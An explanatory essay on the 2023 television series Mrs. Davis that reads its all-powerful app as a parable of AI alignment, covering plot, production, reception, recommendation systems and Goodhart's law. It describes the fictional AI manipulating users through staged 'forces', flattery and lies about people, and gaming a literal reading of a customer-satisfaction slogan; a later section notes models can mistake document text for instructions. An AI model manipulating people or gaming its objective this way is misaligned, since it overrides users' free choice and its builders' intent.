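# Mrs. Davis: the 2023 television series about an all-powerful app, read as a parable of AI alignment

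## What is Mrs. Davis, and how did it come to be made?

*Mrs. Davis* is an eight-episode American science-fiction comedy drama created by Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof and released on the streaming service Peacock in April and May 2023. It is named after an app, an artificial intelligence that talks to nearly everyone on Earth through an earpiece and that American users call Mrs. Davis. The New Republic's *"Mrs. Davis" Is Weirder Than Anything AI Could Dream Up* describes a world in which famine, poverty and war have apparently ended since the app appeared, and life will go well so long as people follow its instructions. Users who complete its tasks, called quests, earn wings, a virtual badge that others can see through a phone. To reach people who won't wear the earpiece, the app relies on human proxies, users who repeat its words aloud. One of the few who refuse the earpiece is Sister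 Simone, a nun played by Betty Gilpin, who wants to shut the app down and insists on calling it "it" where its users say "she".

### The plot

Simone grew up as Elizabeth Abbott, the daughter of two stage magicians. The app revealed the secrets of their trade, and she blames it for the death of her father, Montgomery, in a stunt with acid. In the first episode the app brings about the sale of her convent near Reno, and she finally agrees to speak to it through a schoolteacher. It offers her a wish, and she asks it to switch itself off. It agrees on the condition that she find and destroy the Holy Grail.

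Simone's former boyfriend Wiley, who leads a resistance group, joins her, as does her husband Jay, who is Jesus and works in a falafel restaurant outside ordinary space. The trail leads through Britain and the Vatican. Simone discovers that Wiley didn't earn his wings but got them immediately by accepting an expiration date, the day he has agreed to die. A scientist, Arthur Schrodinger, tells them that his daughter died after drinking from the Grail and that he fed the Grail to a sperm whale. Simone gets an acid-proof diving suit from her mother, Celeste, who is convinced that Montgomery faked his death. Inside the whale, Simone learns that the Virgin Mary made the Grail from her son's skull, which trapped him between life and death. Destroying the Grail will free Jay, but Simone will not see him again.

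In the finale, Simone traces the app to Joy, a programmer who wrote its first version as a pitch to the restaurant chain Buffalo Wild Wings. Simone drinks from the Grail, which turns to dust. Wiley reports for his expiration and survives because the procedure is a ruse. Montgomery, as Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Ending Explained* explains, did fake his death with the app's help, but then really died while hidden in a piano at his own funeral. Simone has a last conversation with the app, with Celeste as its human proxy, and holds it to its promise. The app switches itself off. Users around the world stumble through their first minutes without it while Simone and Wiley ride away. The last shot, which Connolly describes in *How the Mrs. Davis Finale Got Its Wings*, shows a windmill that users had powered in shifts on an exercise bike, still barely turning after the last of them has left.

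### Where the idea came from

The app began as a joke about Covid-19 in early 2020, when Hernandez and Lindelof were talking on the phone while walking their dogs. Hernandez said she wished an app could just tell them what to do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The creators of ‘Mrs. Davis’ have a radical idea for AI*, Lindelof said he wanted one too but would be suspicious of it, since every app he had was "there to sell me things". He then wondered what a benevolent app would look like, and what it would take for him to trust it.

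The two writers barely knew each other at that point. Lindelof had made *Lost*, *The Leftovers* and *Watchmen*, and he no longer wanted the daily work of running a series. Hernandez had spent years on the sitcoms *The Big Bang Theory* and *Young Sheldon*. They came together because Lindelof had read a script of hers and found it unexpectedly funny. Accounts differ on how much of that script survives. Engadget's *'Mrs. Davis' review* treats it as the basis of the series, and Broadcasting & Cable's *‘Mrs. Davis’ Hatched From ‘Creative Blind Date’* describes it as the script of *Mrs. Davis* itself. But in Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Pits a Nun vs. a God-like AI*, Lindelof describes a very different, post-apocalyptic story about nuns who look after children with dates stamped on the soles of their feet. The nuns evidently carried over into the series, which Lindelof sums up as "nun plus A.I.",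 and the stamped dates perhaps did too. The AI came from the phone calls.

The show's creators first imagined an app that only sorted activities into safe and unsafe under the latest Covid rules, they recall in *Let’s talk about ‘Mrs. Davis’ and the show’s wild approach to AI* (2023), a TechCrunch interview reposted by Creative Collaboration. Next they imagined it giving advice on relationships and careers, and then replacing religion. They were reading Janelle Shane's *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, a humorous book that introduces machine learning, and Hernandez took from it the idea that algorithms can be "super dumb and silly". Lindelof was also listening to *Rabbit Hole*, a podcast about how the internet affects people, and he told Engadget that he had become curious about algorithms while going down YouTube and TikTok rabbit holes with his teenage son.

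The technology news of those years was mostly about social media. Lindelof mentions the scandal that broke in 2018 over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. He told the Los Angeles Times he had concluded from it that the platforms collected data about people to sell them ideas as well as products.

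Hernandez named the app after her first- and second-grade teacher. In an interview with Dunlap (2023), *Peacock sci-fi series ‘Mrs. Davis’ premieres at SXSW*, she says the real Mrs. Davis had classes of 30 or 40 children and still made her feel like the only pupil. An AI that adapts to each user would give billions of people the same impression at once. Users in other countries call the app other names, including Mum, Madonna and Mamá, so the maternal tone extends beyond the American version.

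The creators also decided early how the app would differ from other AIs on screen. In WVXU's *Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof on creating the Peacock series 'Mrs. Davis'*, Lindelof says he found it more interesting to imagine an AI that wants to be loved and is "giving us what it thinks we want". He complains that AI on screen only ever goes for the nuclear codes and tries to wipe out or enslave humanity. The word "thinks" matters because the trouble in the series starts when what people want differs from what the app thinks they want.

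### What changed before the release

The series was not a response to chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a little over two and a half years after the phone call. Peacock had ordered the series long before then, and filming was under way that August. Hernandez was glad of the timing. She joked that if ChatGPT had become famous before the scripts were in, "we wouldn’t have gotten anything done", as Weiss reports in *'Mrs. Davis' writers created their own AI algorithm*.

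By the spring of 2023, millions of people had talked to a chatbot, and one chatbot had made headlines by declaring its love to a New York Times reporter. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others had signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to AI development. Lindelof told Dunlap that the things he had been anxious about two years earlier were "now creating mainstream anxiety". He also worried, in remarks that Weiss quotes, that new articles about how stupid chatbots were might undercut the premise of an all-knowing machine.

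The writers conceived the series with feeds and advertising in mind, but when it aired, viewers were thinking about chatbots. The app has features of both feeds and chatbots. It hands out tasks and badges as a social platform might, which is why the Los Angeles Times column calls it "more TikTok than SkyNet", referring to the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. It also talks privately with each user, which no feed did in 2020.

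The creators have not been entirely consistent about the show's message. In an interview that Creative Collaboration reposted, they deny that the series is against technology, and Hernandez says it was meant to provoke discussion about whether all this is good for people. But Lindelof told the Los Angeles Times that Simone comes along to determine whether the app should be on or off, and added, "but man I hope she really turns it off!"

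### Production and reception

Peacock ordered ten episodes on 27 May 2021 without a pilot. Warner Bros.'s *"Mrs. Davis" Receives New Series Order from Peacock* (2021) did not reveal the plot and described the series only as an "exploration of faith versus technology". Hernandez was the showrunner, the writer-producer in charge of the series, and Lindelof wrote and produced with her. They ended up making eight episodes, which both described to Den of Geek before the release as a "closed loop" with a conclusive ending.

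Some of the writers knew the technology first-hand. Jonny Sun, a doctoral candidate at MIT, had a background in machine learning and evolutionary robotics, and Nadra Widatalla came from gaming. Sun built the program that wrote the episode titles. The writers gave it an episode's synopsis and script, and it returned a title, though at first some of its titles were 35 or even 100 words long. Sun trained several models over several months before the team settled on one, which apparently generated its own name, Larry Bel-Air. The second episode, which features a gang of Germans, got the title "Zwei Sie Piel mit Seitung Sie Wirtschaftung", which sounds like German but means nothing. According to the Golden Globes' website, the team corrupted the program's titles afterwards to make them sound less human.

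The first two episodes premiered at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, on 14 March 2023. Some later accounts give 11 March, but Peacock (2023) announced the screening for 5 p.m. on the 14th. Four episodes went online on 20 April and the others followed weekly until 18 May. That month Peacock moved the series from the drama categories of the Emmys to those for limited series, which tell a complete story in one season, and the press reported that no second season was planned.

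Critics liked the series. On Rotten Tomatoes, 92 per cent of 59 reviews were positive, which mainly shows how few critics disliked it, and the average rating was 8.1 out of 10. Metacritic's weighted average of critics' scores was 78 out of 100, based on 23 reviews. The series received eight award nominations but won none. Three were from the Television Critics Association, including one for Gilpin, who was also nominated for an Independent Spirit Award and a Critics' Choice Super Award. The only Emmy nomination was for the sound editing of the first episode.

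### Feeds, ratings and alignment

The YouTube and TikTok feeds that caught Lindelof's attention run on recommendation systems, software that predicts how a person will respond to each of many items and shows those with the highest predicted response. For each item in a pool of, say, a few thousand videos or posts, the system estimates how likely the user is to click, reply or keep watching, based on what this user and similar users did before. It combines the estimates into a single score, sorts the items by score and records what the user does to improve the next round of predictions. When a company uses these responses to measure success, they are called engagement. The ranking depends heavily on how each response is scored. Suppose that a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 30 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, so its expected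 score is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. An insulting political remark has a 5 per cent chance of a like and an 8 per cent chance of a reply, so its expected score is 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85. The insult goes to the top of the feed, although the user is six times as likely to like the photo. The system favours the insult because a reply earns more points than a like, without anyone having programmed a preference for insults.

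The company counts replies because they are easy to count, while it cannot see whether an evening on its service was worth the user's time. A restaurant owner who lives abroad can have the same difficulty. The owner wants good meals but cannot taste them, so he judges the manager only by the restaurant's average star rating online. The rating is a stand-in measure, a quantity that somebody works to raise because the real goal cannot be measured directly. For a while this goes well, since better cooking does bring better ratings. But the manager can also raise the rating without improving the food, by offering a free dessert to anyone who posts five stars or finding reasons to turn away regulars who grumble. The harder the manager works on the rating, the less accurately it reflects the quality of the meals, a pattern that economists call Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles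 Goodhart. A cleverer manager will find more ways to raise the rating, including ways that the owner would never have thought to forbid.

If the manager is replaced by software, the owner has a problem of alignment: getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, and deciding whose intentions and which of their interests count. Better measurement would help with the first part, the gap between the rating and the meals. The second part would remain even if the owner could read every diner's satisfaction directly at the end of the meal. A man whose doctor has told him to avoid sugar might order a third dessert and go home delighted, while neighbours who never eat there lie awake because of the noise. Somebody has to decide whether the restaurant should serve what the man wants tonight or what he will be glad of next year, and whether the neighbours have a say, because no measurement can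 settle those questions. Lindelof's question on the phone in 2020, what a benevolent app would look like, is largely about this second part.

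## How does an app with no body get the world to obey it?

The New Republic points out that the app in *Mrs. Davis* has no physical form and needs its users to speak and act for it. In the Vulture feature *‘If That App Existed, It Would Replace God’*, Hernandez says the app's superpower is that it won't turn people into sheep, because they will "willingly surrender themselves to her influence".

### The earpiece and the human proxies

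The series introduces the app through Arthur Schrodinger, the scientist who fed the Grail to a whale. He has never heard of the app when a ship rescues him after ten years on a desert island. Within an hour a crew member knows his life story. She tells him, "The world was broken when you disappeared, Mr. Schrodinger, but the Algorithm fixed it," a line that TV Obsessive's *Mrs. Davis S1E1 Recap and Analysis* (2023) lists among the episode's best. She credits the app with stopping war and famine and offers him an earbud to ask it anything. Her account may be unreliable, since users presumably get most of their news from the app, but anyone who believes it has a good reason to do as the app says.

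TechRadar's *In Mrs. Davis, AI is almost identical to magic* notes that the earbuds are AirPods and other familiar brands, so joining takes little more than a phone and headphones. Viewers never hear the app's voice. Hernandez told WVXU that she thinks the app takes on whatever voice each user needs to hear, while Lindelof prefers not to know. He compares the arrangement to Moses coming down to report what God has said. A user's friends can't hear the app either, which makes it hard for them to argue with what it has just told her.

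The app uses human proxies to reach people who refuse the earpiece. In the first episode, Simone rescues a man from con artists, and the app calls him and asks for her. Later, two little girls in a restaurant give her directions to a meeting, and on a train in Britain a woman sits down in front of her and speaks for "Mum", as the app is called there. According to a personal review titled *Mrs. Davis*, proxying takes a minute or two and makes the app seem slightly more human and the humans slightly more robotic. It also makes the app harder to refuse than a notification would be, because to ignore it on the train Simone has to be rude to a friendly stranger. At the Hollywood premiere, men in suits with devices pressed to their ears asked guests if they minded being "proxied" to, which caused about as much discomfort as laughter, according to the Los Angeles Times.

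### Quests and wings

Users who do listen get quests. Hernandez and Lindelof were thinking of Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game in which players walk around real streets to catch creatures that appear on their screens. In the app's version, players do good deeds to win a pair of angel's wings. The finale reveals that the wings have a more mundane origin.

The man who destroys the convent's jam wants those wings. The nuns make their living from strawberry jam and are out on a delivery when a craving for shaved ice comes up. FILMHOUNDS's *Mrs Davis and the age of AI* describes how billboards along the route feed the craving and lead to a shaved-ice stand, which is a trap. A man with a giant magnifying glass blows up the truck, and Simone, spattered with jam, chases him through the desert. The New Republic sees in him a great longing for the wings and a strange detachment from what he is doing to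 other people. He doesn't need a grudge against nuns or any idea why the app wants the jam gone, and neither does whoever put up the billboards or ran the stand.

Quests can also be kind. In the second episode, a widower is looking for his late wife's piano. The app finds all the Wurlitzer pianos from 1948 and gets them to a field, where he finds hers. Simone admits that in the previous day's confusion she forgot even to pray for him, and TV Obsessive judges that the app did more for him than she did.

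The windmill that users turn with an exercise bike takes less effort from each person but more coordination. No rider has to pedal for long or care about windmills. The app only has to make sure that someone is always pedaling.

The wings make a user's service visible to others, but only through a phone. Simone travels to Scotland with Wiley without noticing that he has any. According to TV Obsessive's *Mrs. Davis S1E3 Recap and Analysis* (2023), she learns of them from another man at a contest there, and two phones pointed at Wiley show glowing wings on his back. He had believed for years that Simone left him because she thought he was a coward, and he accepted his expiration date so that people would look at him and see that he mattered. The wings can win him that recognition only from people who use the app, because anyone who gives it up can no longer see who has them.

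### Main characters and clichés

Wings reward people for what they have already done. To get them started, the app tells them a flattering story about themselves. At their first meeting it assures Simone that she is "quite literally the only person on the planet" who can do what it is about to ask, and it says much the same the next time, through a different human proxy. JQ, one of the leaders of Wiley's resistance group, tells her that the app has "Chosen-Oned" her, as it has an expert in world religions, a priest who lost his faith and a professor of antiquities. Lindelof told WVXU that he has written his own share of chosen ones and found it funny to imagine an AI that tells everyone they are the one. Vulture's *Mrs. Davis Recap* notes that the app sometimes also provides the enemies a hero needs by lying about people.

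The app can make each of its billions of users feel like a hero through an earpiece, but it can't give them all an audience. According to the Los Angeles Times, it keeps users engrossed by choosing a few "main characters" for the others to follow, and a nun who despises AI makes great content. When Simone comes ashore with the Grail in the seventh episode, a crowd of users confronts her on the beach. Even her hostility helps the app, because it gives everyone else a story to watch, so she can't escape the role by being more hostile.

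The app gives her a well-worn story. When Wiley learns that she has a quest, he correctly guesses that it is for the Holy Grail. TV Obsessive wonders if he is secretly working for the app, but he may just know what kind of quest it tends to assign. The Los Angeles Times explains that the app often uses the Grail plot because it turns up in so many of the texts the app draws on. Lindelof explains that software that has to give people what they want will settle on what is familiar to them, which in storytelling means clichés.

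Both explanations can be true at once. Suppose a program has to invent an adventure for a stranger, and its data contain ten thousand quests for a sacred object and three for a lost tax return. The sacred object is the safer choice because it usually comes next in such stories and plenty of people have evidently enjoyed it. The tax return might suit this particular stranger better, but the program has almost no evidence for that.

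### A teacher's name

Den of Geek points out that the app has no known official name. People around the world have given it their own. The pope calls it Madonna, a title of the Virgin Mary, and the prime minister of Spain calls it Mamá. Americans call it Mrs. Davis, which suggests a teacher rather than a mother. Hernandez says that roughly 70 per cent of the people she talks to about the series once had a Mrs. Davis as a teacher, a coach or another notable figure.

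Hernandez's own Mrs. Davis was a powerful woman who would take a child aside and whisper something kind. In Rotten Tomatoes' *Betty Gilpin & Co. on Deciphering Mrs. Davis*, Hernandez adds that the writers also wanted someone who would "drop the hammer if we were stepping out of line". Most adults can remember doing what a primary-school teacher told them without asking why, and many did it because they wanted to please her. The wings that the app awards its users are much like the gold stars on a classroom wall.

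Simone corrects everyone who calls the app "she". The New Republic sees her objection as partly religious, since a nun can hardly approve of granting personhood to a computer, and partly about keeping stories separate from reality. JQ puts it more bluntly: "Nobody calls Facebook 'Doug'!" The Los Angeles Times gives a practical reason for siding with them. People tend to trust other people more than machines, so they will engage more readily with a program that seems human.

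### The magician's force

In a card trick, a force makes someone take a particular card while they believe they are choosing freely. For the classic force, the magician runs the deck from one hand to the other and times it so that the right card is under the spectator's fingers as she reaches out. Another method uses two face-down cards. The magician asks the spectator to point to one, then gives it to her if it's the card he wants her to have, or takes it away and leaves her the other if it isn't. Her choice is real, but she ends up with the same card either way. Lindelof told the Los Angeles Times that he has a similar worry about technology, that people's decisions may be "generated algorithmically versus of our own free will". Users do choose what to watch on a feed, but from options that software has selected.

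As a child, Simone helped with her parents' magic show by sitting in the audience and pretending to be a random girl, while a couple called Tina and Larry posed as her parents. The New Republic puts great weight on the fact that her father came to pick her up afterwards and the act was over. But the act sometimes continued at home. Her father once wept and told her he thought her mother hated him, which got her to go into her mother's workshop for him, where a crossbow bolt hit her in the side. The same episode includes the line "You should know a force when you see one, Elizabeth."

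The app uses this childhood to approach her. After the jam is destroyed and the convent sold, Simone follows the girls' directions to her old classroom, where a kindergarten teacher speaks for the app. It cheerfully confesses that it wrecked her life as a "classic force" to bring her there. It also gives her a queen of hearts. The writers and their magic consultant, Teller, decided that her father considered this the most romantic card in the deck. The app then sends Tina and Larry to drive her to the field of pianos. After the ride, a phone number on the back of the card leads her to London.

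TV Obsessive objects that the meeting is no classic force, since Simone knows all along that the app is manipulating her into it and never thinks it was her own idea. That seems right, because the app kept pressing her until she gave in. The wish it offers her in the classroom is a better example of a force. Simone may ask for anything within the laws of nature, and she asks the app to switch itself off. She sees this as an act of defiance, but the app would have demanded the same quest in return for any wish. The comparison with the two cards is imperfect, because the app later keeps its promise and her choice matters a great deal.

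People can stage this sort of deception without an AI. Wiley's resistance group does it to convince Simone that the app stages events. The group captures the Germans who had kidnapped her and questions them on a roof while she watches. One of them falls, and his terrified companion confesses that they are only actors, earning their wings. Simone believes him, unaware that the man who fell has landed safely in a rig.

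### Is the app a recommendation system?

Many characters call the app the Algorithm, and Lindelof described it to WVXU as "an algorithm and an AI sort of combined". In everyday speech, "the algorithm" has come to mean a recommendation system, the software that chooses what to show people on a feed by predicting how they will respond.

The app makes predictions about individuals. When Simone says in the classroom that wishes are for little girls, it guesses that she heard this from someone who had a lot of disappointment in life. Two episodes later, viewers learn that this was her mother. Lindelof told Rotten Tomatoes that an algorithm has only this kind of prediction to go on, since it can only "tell you what it thinks you want to hear". The app also chooses what people see next. The shaved-ice billboards are close to ordinary targeted advertising, in that the app guesses what somebody craves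 and then shows them pictures that make the craving worse.

But a recommendation system only picks from existing items. It can't ask users what they meant, bargain with them as the app does with Simone, or have items made to order. A feed might show the widower advertisements for old pianos, while the app fills a field with pianos. It does this by giving some users physical tasks that shape what happens to others. The man with the magnifying glass is a user finishing his own quest, but the app has also put him on the road for the nuns to encounter. Social platforms have a weak version of this, since people tend to post more of whatever earned them likes last time, but a feed doesn't give a particular user instructions to carry out.

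In this respect the app resembles a ride-hailing service more than a feed. A ride-hailing service sends drivers to pick up strangers, though unlike the app it pays them in money. The app combines that kind of dispatching with a feed's predictions and a chatbot's conversation. Calling it a recommendation system accurately describes the predictions but leaves out the people it dispatches. The app isn't limited, as a feed is, to what people happen to have posted.

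### Is it omnipotent?

The app acts in the physical world only through people. Jay warns Simone that it is "all-knowing and all-powerful", and Looper's *The Mrs. Davis Episode 2 Moment That May Show The Algorithm's Weakness* calls it an "omnipotent supercomputer", but neither description is literally true. The app itself limits Simone's wish to what the laws of nature allow. JQ believes that it runs on a server farm that needs human caretakers, and that the Grail quest is really a test to find one.

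The personal review titled *Mrs. Davis* goes further and argues that the app doesn't control the world at all. It answers questions, and people assume the answers are right, much as drivers follow Google Maps down a dirt road to a collapsed bridge. This understates what the app does, since it also hands out quests and goes to enormous trouble over a nun who has asked it nothing. The review is right, though, that the app's power rests on people's trust in its judgement. Looper makes the related point that the app has to seem to know everything to stay in control. Its slips therefore threaten that control. Tina, speaking to Simone for the app, suddenly says "Redirect, 1042, Sandy Springs" when the conversation turns to Simone's mother. If users saw more slips like that, they might start to doubt the rest of the app's advice.

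Power that depends on people's cooperation can still overwhelm someone who doesn't cooperate. The app cannot make Simone put in an earpiece, but it can take away her home, her work and the women she lives with, because enough other people do as it asks. A single user can't do much about this by refusing. If the man with the magnifying glass had gone home, somebody else would have wanted the wings. Users would have to stop in large numbers at the same time, while the app speaks privately to each of them and knows what they like to hear. In the series they stop only when the app does, and the windmill slows down because nobody is arranging the next shift on the exercise bike.

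## How did a restaurant handbook become a quest for the Holy Grail?

The app's billions of users trust it without knowing where it came from. According to Looper's *The Ending Of Mrs. Davis Explained*, only the family of the woman who programmed it knows. Simone finds out in the finale and is furious, because the truth is much sillier than what she had imagined her enemy to be.

### Joy's pitch

The episode opens in 2013, when Joy, an idealistic programmer played by Ashley Romans, presents an app to a group of executives. Connolly quotes her asking what it would be like if technology "actually helped us instead of harming us". Her app would reward people for helping each other. Popsugar's *"Mrs. Davis"'s Absolutely Bonkers Ending, Explained* describes her promising a more compassionate world through "incentivizing acts of service". According to The Cinemaholic's *Who Made Mrs Davis?*, the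 app would collect data about its users to work out what each of them wanted, and once it knew them well enough, it could design quests for them. The app is doing roughly this ten years later.

The scene initially hides who the executives work for. Screen Rant notes that for much of it viewers see only the letters "NG" of a sign, and the director, Owen Harris, says it was fun to decide how much of the sign to reveal. The company is Buffalo Wild Wings, an American chain of sports bars that sells chicken wings. Joy later tells Simone she thought a major brand would be the easiest way to spread the app around the world. Primetimer's *Mrs. Davis, Beau Is Afraid, and the Year of Controlling Mothers* compares her plan to a Trojan horse, with mutual aid hidden inside a product that everyone loves. But the chain wanted a simple app for its customers. Joy "kinda overshot" that, as SYFY WIRE's *The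 Ending of Peacock's Mrs. Davis Explained* puts it, and the chain turned her down. According to Looper, the chain had hired her to design the app, but most accounts mention only a pitch.

Joy then removed the references to the brand and put the rest of the code online as open source, for anyone to read, copy and change. The finale skips the years in which the rejected prototype took over the world, so viewers never learn who paid for its computers or why no larger company brought out a rival. Den of Geek supposes that other people altered the code before it somehow got onto everyone's phones.

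The app's malfunctions lead Simone to Joy. Johnston recalls in *Mrs. Davis Perfected the Mystery Box Show* that the human proxies glitch each time Simone mentions her mother. Tina's outburst about 1042 and Sandy Springs was one of these glitches. When Simone comes ashore with the Grail, the crowd on the beach sings the 1980s hit "Electric Avenue", and she works out that the address is 1042 Electric Avenue, in a neighbourhood that, according to High On Films, people called Sandy Springs in the seventies. Because the word "mother" always set off the glitches, she expects to find the app's creator there.

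Accounts differ on whether the app meant to send her there. Popsugar reports Simone's view that, in some strange way, it wanted to go home. Primetimer attributes both the outbursts and the singing to faulty subroutines, small pieces of code that each do a particular job. The people on the beach do what they hear in their earpieces, so their all singing the same song could look deliberate and still come from a single fault that reached everyone at once.

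Simone arrives during a family birthday party and calls Joy the app's mother. Joy objects, and Collins lists her corrections in *"Mrs. Davis" thoughts, Season One, Episode Eight*: the app is an "it", has subroutines rather than a subconscious, and had a coder rather than a mother. Joy now lives without such technology, and she is amazed and amused to hear of the quest. She gives Simone permission to destroy the app, but that permission can only be moral, since Joy released her code to everybody and can't call back the copies.

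Retellings of this story often oversimplify it by having the restaurant chain take over the world. Den of Geek jokes that the app is technically the chain's property, and Harris told TVLine's *Mrs. Davis Director Breaks Down That Finale Reveal* that it "was actually developed just to sell Buffalo Wild Wings". Neither is true within the story, where Joy had larger plans from the start and the chain never adopted the app. The series doesn't show any company running it. This matters to the alignment parable because an owner might have noticed a bad instruction and corrected it. The chain has no reason to think its handbook is still in the code, and Joy stopped maintaining the code long ago.

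### What the app kept

Joy removed the chain's name, but Digital Trends points out that the app still follows the original specifications. Den of Geek says she had to upload page one of the employee handbook, and that page stayed in the app, along with several ordinary marketing devices. Connolly lists the wings, expiration dates and birthday gifts among the clues the writers planted in earlier episodes, and Looper adds the bar codes that go with the expiration dates.

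| Handbook phrase or marketing device | What a restaurant means by it | What the app did with it |
|---|---|---|
| "100 percent customer satisfaction is our Holy Grail" | Staff should try hard to please every customer | Sent Simone to find the actual Holy Grail and destroy it |
| Chicken wings | Food that customers order or earn as a reward | Gave users virtual wings, visible through a phone, for completing quests |
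| Expiry date on a coupon | The last day on which a customer can use a discount | Gave users who took wings at once a date on which they had agreed to die, with a bar code tattoo |
| Free birthday gift | A reason for the customer to come back | Gave everyone a birthday gift |

The birthday gift kept its meaning, since a present is still a present whoever gives it. The wings are no longer chicken wings, but they still work as a reward. The expiry date went badly wrong because its meaning depends on what expires. On a coupon, it limits how long a company has to honour a discount, and few customers mind when the coupon expires.

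Accounts differ on which document contains the sentence about the Grail. *Should We Be Scared of Buffalo Wild Wings?*, a Vulture article, calls it the "No. 1 Golden Rule" of the employee manual, while Looper puts it in the app's mission statement. The manual version is more common, and it is funnier because the chain wrote that page for restaurant staff, not for a computer that runs the world.

### Why Buffalo Wild Wings?

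The writers had the slogan before they chose the restaurant. Lindelof told Connolly that the idea of customer satisfaction as a Holy Grail was in the code as soon as the writers knew there would be a Grail quest. He and Hernandez are sports fans who kept seeing Buffalo Wild Wings advertisements during games, so they chose that chain to go with the line. The writers therefore seem to have made up the most important sentence in the handbook before they had seen the real handbook.

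The idea of expiration dates came before the coupon, which gave it a comic explanation. The Daily Beast's *Nuns, Nazis, and Magic* explains that everyone is born with an expiration date in *Mercy House*, the Hernandez script about nuns that brought the two writers together.

For a long time the chain's name was a placeholder. Hernandez told SYFY WIRE's *The Buffalo Wild Wings Connection Explained in Mrs. Davis* that they also tried other names because they were sure the company would never agree. Lindelof said they were more nervous about meeting its executives than about pitching the series. The chain's chief marketing officer told Vulture that Lindelof had called its publicity team to say the show would work only if the company took part. Warner Bros. sent the chain all the scripts before filming.

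Once the company had agreed, the writers went through its employee handbook for details to hide in earlier episodes. They left out blue cheese, the usual dip for Buffalo wings, because they thought it would give away the twist. Hernandez says none of this was product placement. The chain and Peacock did a little joint advertising after the finale. The chain put a *Mrs. Davis* poster on its website next to an offer of six boneless wings for a dollar with any burger, and Peacock raffled ten gift cards and a bottle of sauce.

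Lindelof gives two reasons for wanting so silly an origin. First, he likes elaborate build-ups to a stupid ending. He compares the twist to Dumb Starbucks, a coffee shop that the comedian Nathan Fielder opened as a prank, and says he liked the idea of being very pretentious until "you turn the card over" and it's just stupid. Second, he says people imagine something like Skynet when they think of powerful algorithms, although companies make them "in order to sell us something". Hernandez wanted viewers to discover a corporation behind the app. Harris had noticed that films about AI always hint at something sinister and then give a disappointing explanation, which a chicken-wing app can't do in the same way because nobody was expecting it to be impressive.

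Gilpin told Uproxx that the creators had talked to her about how AI is "not very smart", and that she thinks the twist moves the blame from the algorithm to the people who use it. Critics tended to blame the corporations instead, as Vulture's *Mrs. Davis Wasn't Really About AI After All* does. The plot doesn't quite support Lindelof's point about selling, because Joy's app has a seller's slogan but nothing to sell. The app keeps pleasing customers for a company that never wanted it.

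The real chain has an app too. Vulture's writer installed it and agreed to all the tracking, but never received a quest. The app had no conversational AI, but customers could earn points towards wings by answering trivia questions or betting on sports. A thousand trivia points won a month of free wings, and only one person on the leaderboard had earned that many.

### Two explanations for the quest

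When Simone asks why she had to chase a cup around the world, Joy guesses that the code can't satisfy every customer, so it is "gaming for that by taking your holy bowl out of the equation", as Johnston quotes her. Simone calls this dumb, and Joy agrees that algorithms are "super dumb".

Her guess is consistent with more than one line of reasoning. Looper thinks the app destroys the Grail to make sense of an instruction it can't carry out. In The Cinemaholic's version, the app wants to be rid of the instruction and believes the requirement will vanish with the cup. An employee who can't meet a sales target might reason this way if he believed the target was a physical object in the manager's office. The Cinemaholic gets the restaurant chain's name wrong, calling it "Buffalo Chicken Wings", so it may be less reliable, but its version fits Joy's words at least as well.

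The Virgin Mary gives another explanation for the quest. Inside the whale, she asks Simone to destroy the Grail so that Jay can rest. The Mary Sue's *The Irreverent Mysticism in 'Mrs. Davis' Is Exactly What We Need* interprets this scene to mean that Mary chose Simone for the task and used the app to guide her to the Grail.

This accounts for some things that Joy's guess doesn't. A garbled slogan might lead a program to look for a cup, but it doesn't explain why the cup exists or why the app picked Simone. As a child, Simone received part of a liver from Arthur Schrodinger's daughter, Clara, who had drunk from the Grail. Schrodinger thinks the transplant gives Simone the best chance of surviving a sip. Looper says the app found her through its enormous capacity for data. That is possible, but a program able to identify her as the best candidate might also be expected to recognise a figure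 of speech.

Both explanations could be true, since Mary could have used a mistake that was already in the code. But they differ on whether the quest was a failure. To Joy, it is a bug that wasted weeks of a nun's life. If Mary was behind it, the same bug released Mary's son after two thousand years, and the app did a great deal of good without understanding what it was doing. The parable about AI has to rest on Joy's guess, though, because Mary's intervention offers no guidance to people who build software.

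### What exactly went wrong?

Several things are wrong with the code that Joy describes, and repairing one of them would leave the others in place.

The joke is that the app takes a figure of speech literally. In business talk, a Holy Grail is something that everybody wants and nobody has managed to get, but the app takes it as the name of an object. A manager who calls complete satisfaction a Holy Grail doesn't expect to achieve it, so the app also misses the only hint in the sentence that the target is out of reach. An app that recognised the metaphor wouldn't send anyone into a whale, but it might still try to satisfy everybody.

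The slogan shouldn't have been directing the app. A program can store a text without acting on it, so for the slogan to have influenced the app, some part of Joy's code must have treated the handbook as a statement of the app's purpose. When she cleaned up the code, she was looking for references to the brand. The slogan presumably survived because it doesn't mention the brand.

In 2013 a program would have needed unusual code to take its purpose from a staff manual. This part of the story is more believable now, because developers typically give chatbots standing instructions in ordinary sentences. The model reads these as text, together with the user's message and any attached documents. A line left in the instructions by accident can affect every answer, and the model can sometimes mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. If Joy had deleted page one, she would have removed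 the satisfaction target as well as the Grail. The app would have kept her own aim of rewarding acts of service, but it would still have needed a way to tell helpful acts from unwelcome ones.

Complete satisfaction would be a bad target even if Joy had meant it. A restaurant that pleases 95 customers out of 100 will usually stop there, because winning over the last five would cost more than they spend. A target of 100 per cent has no such stopping point. If the app has five billion users and satisfies 99.9 per cent of them, five million are still unsatisfied, and it can make progress only by working on them. This may be why it goes to so much trouble over a nun who hates it. The Cinemaholic names people like Simone and Wiley as the reason the app can never reach its goal. Simone isn't a customer, but the app evidently counts everyone, whereas a restaurant can ignore people who never come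 in.

A lower target would help, though perhaps less than one would hope. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a very capable AI that has to make exactly one million paper clips. Because it can never be completely certain that it has counted them correctly, it keeps checking, using more and more resources to remove the last bit of doubt. An app that had to satisfy only 95 per cent of its users could likewise go on checking for ever that it had done so.

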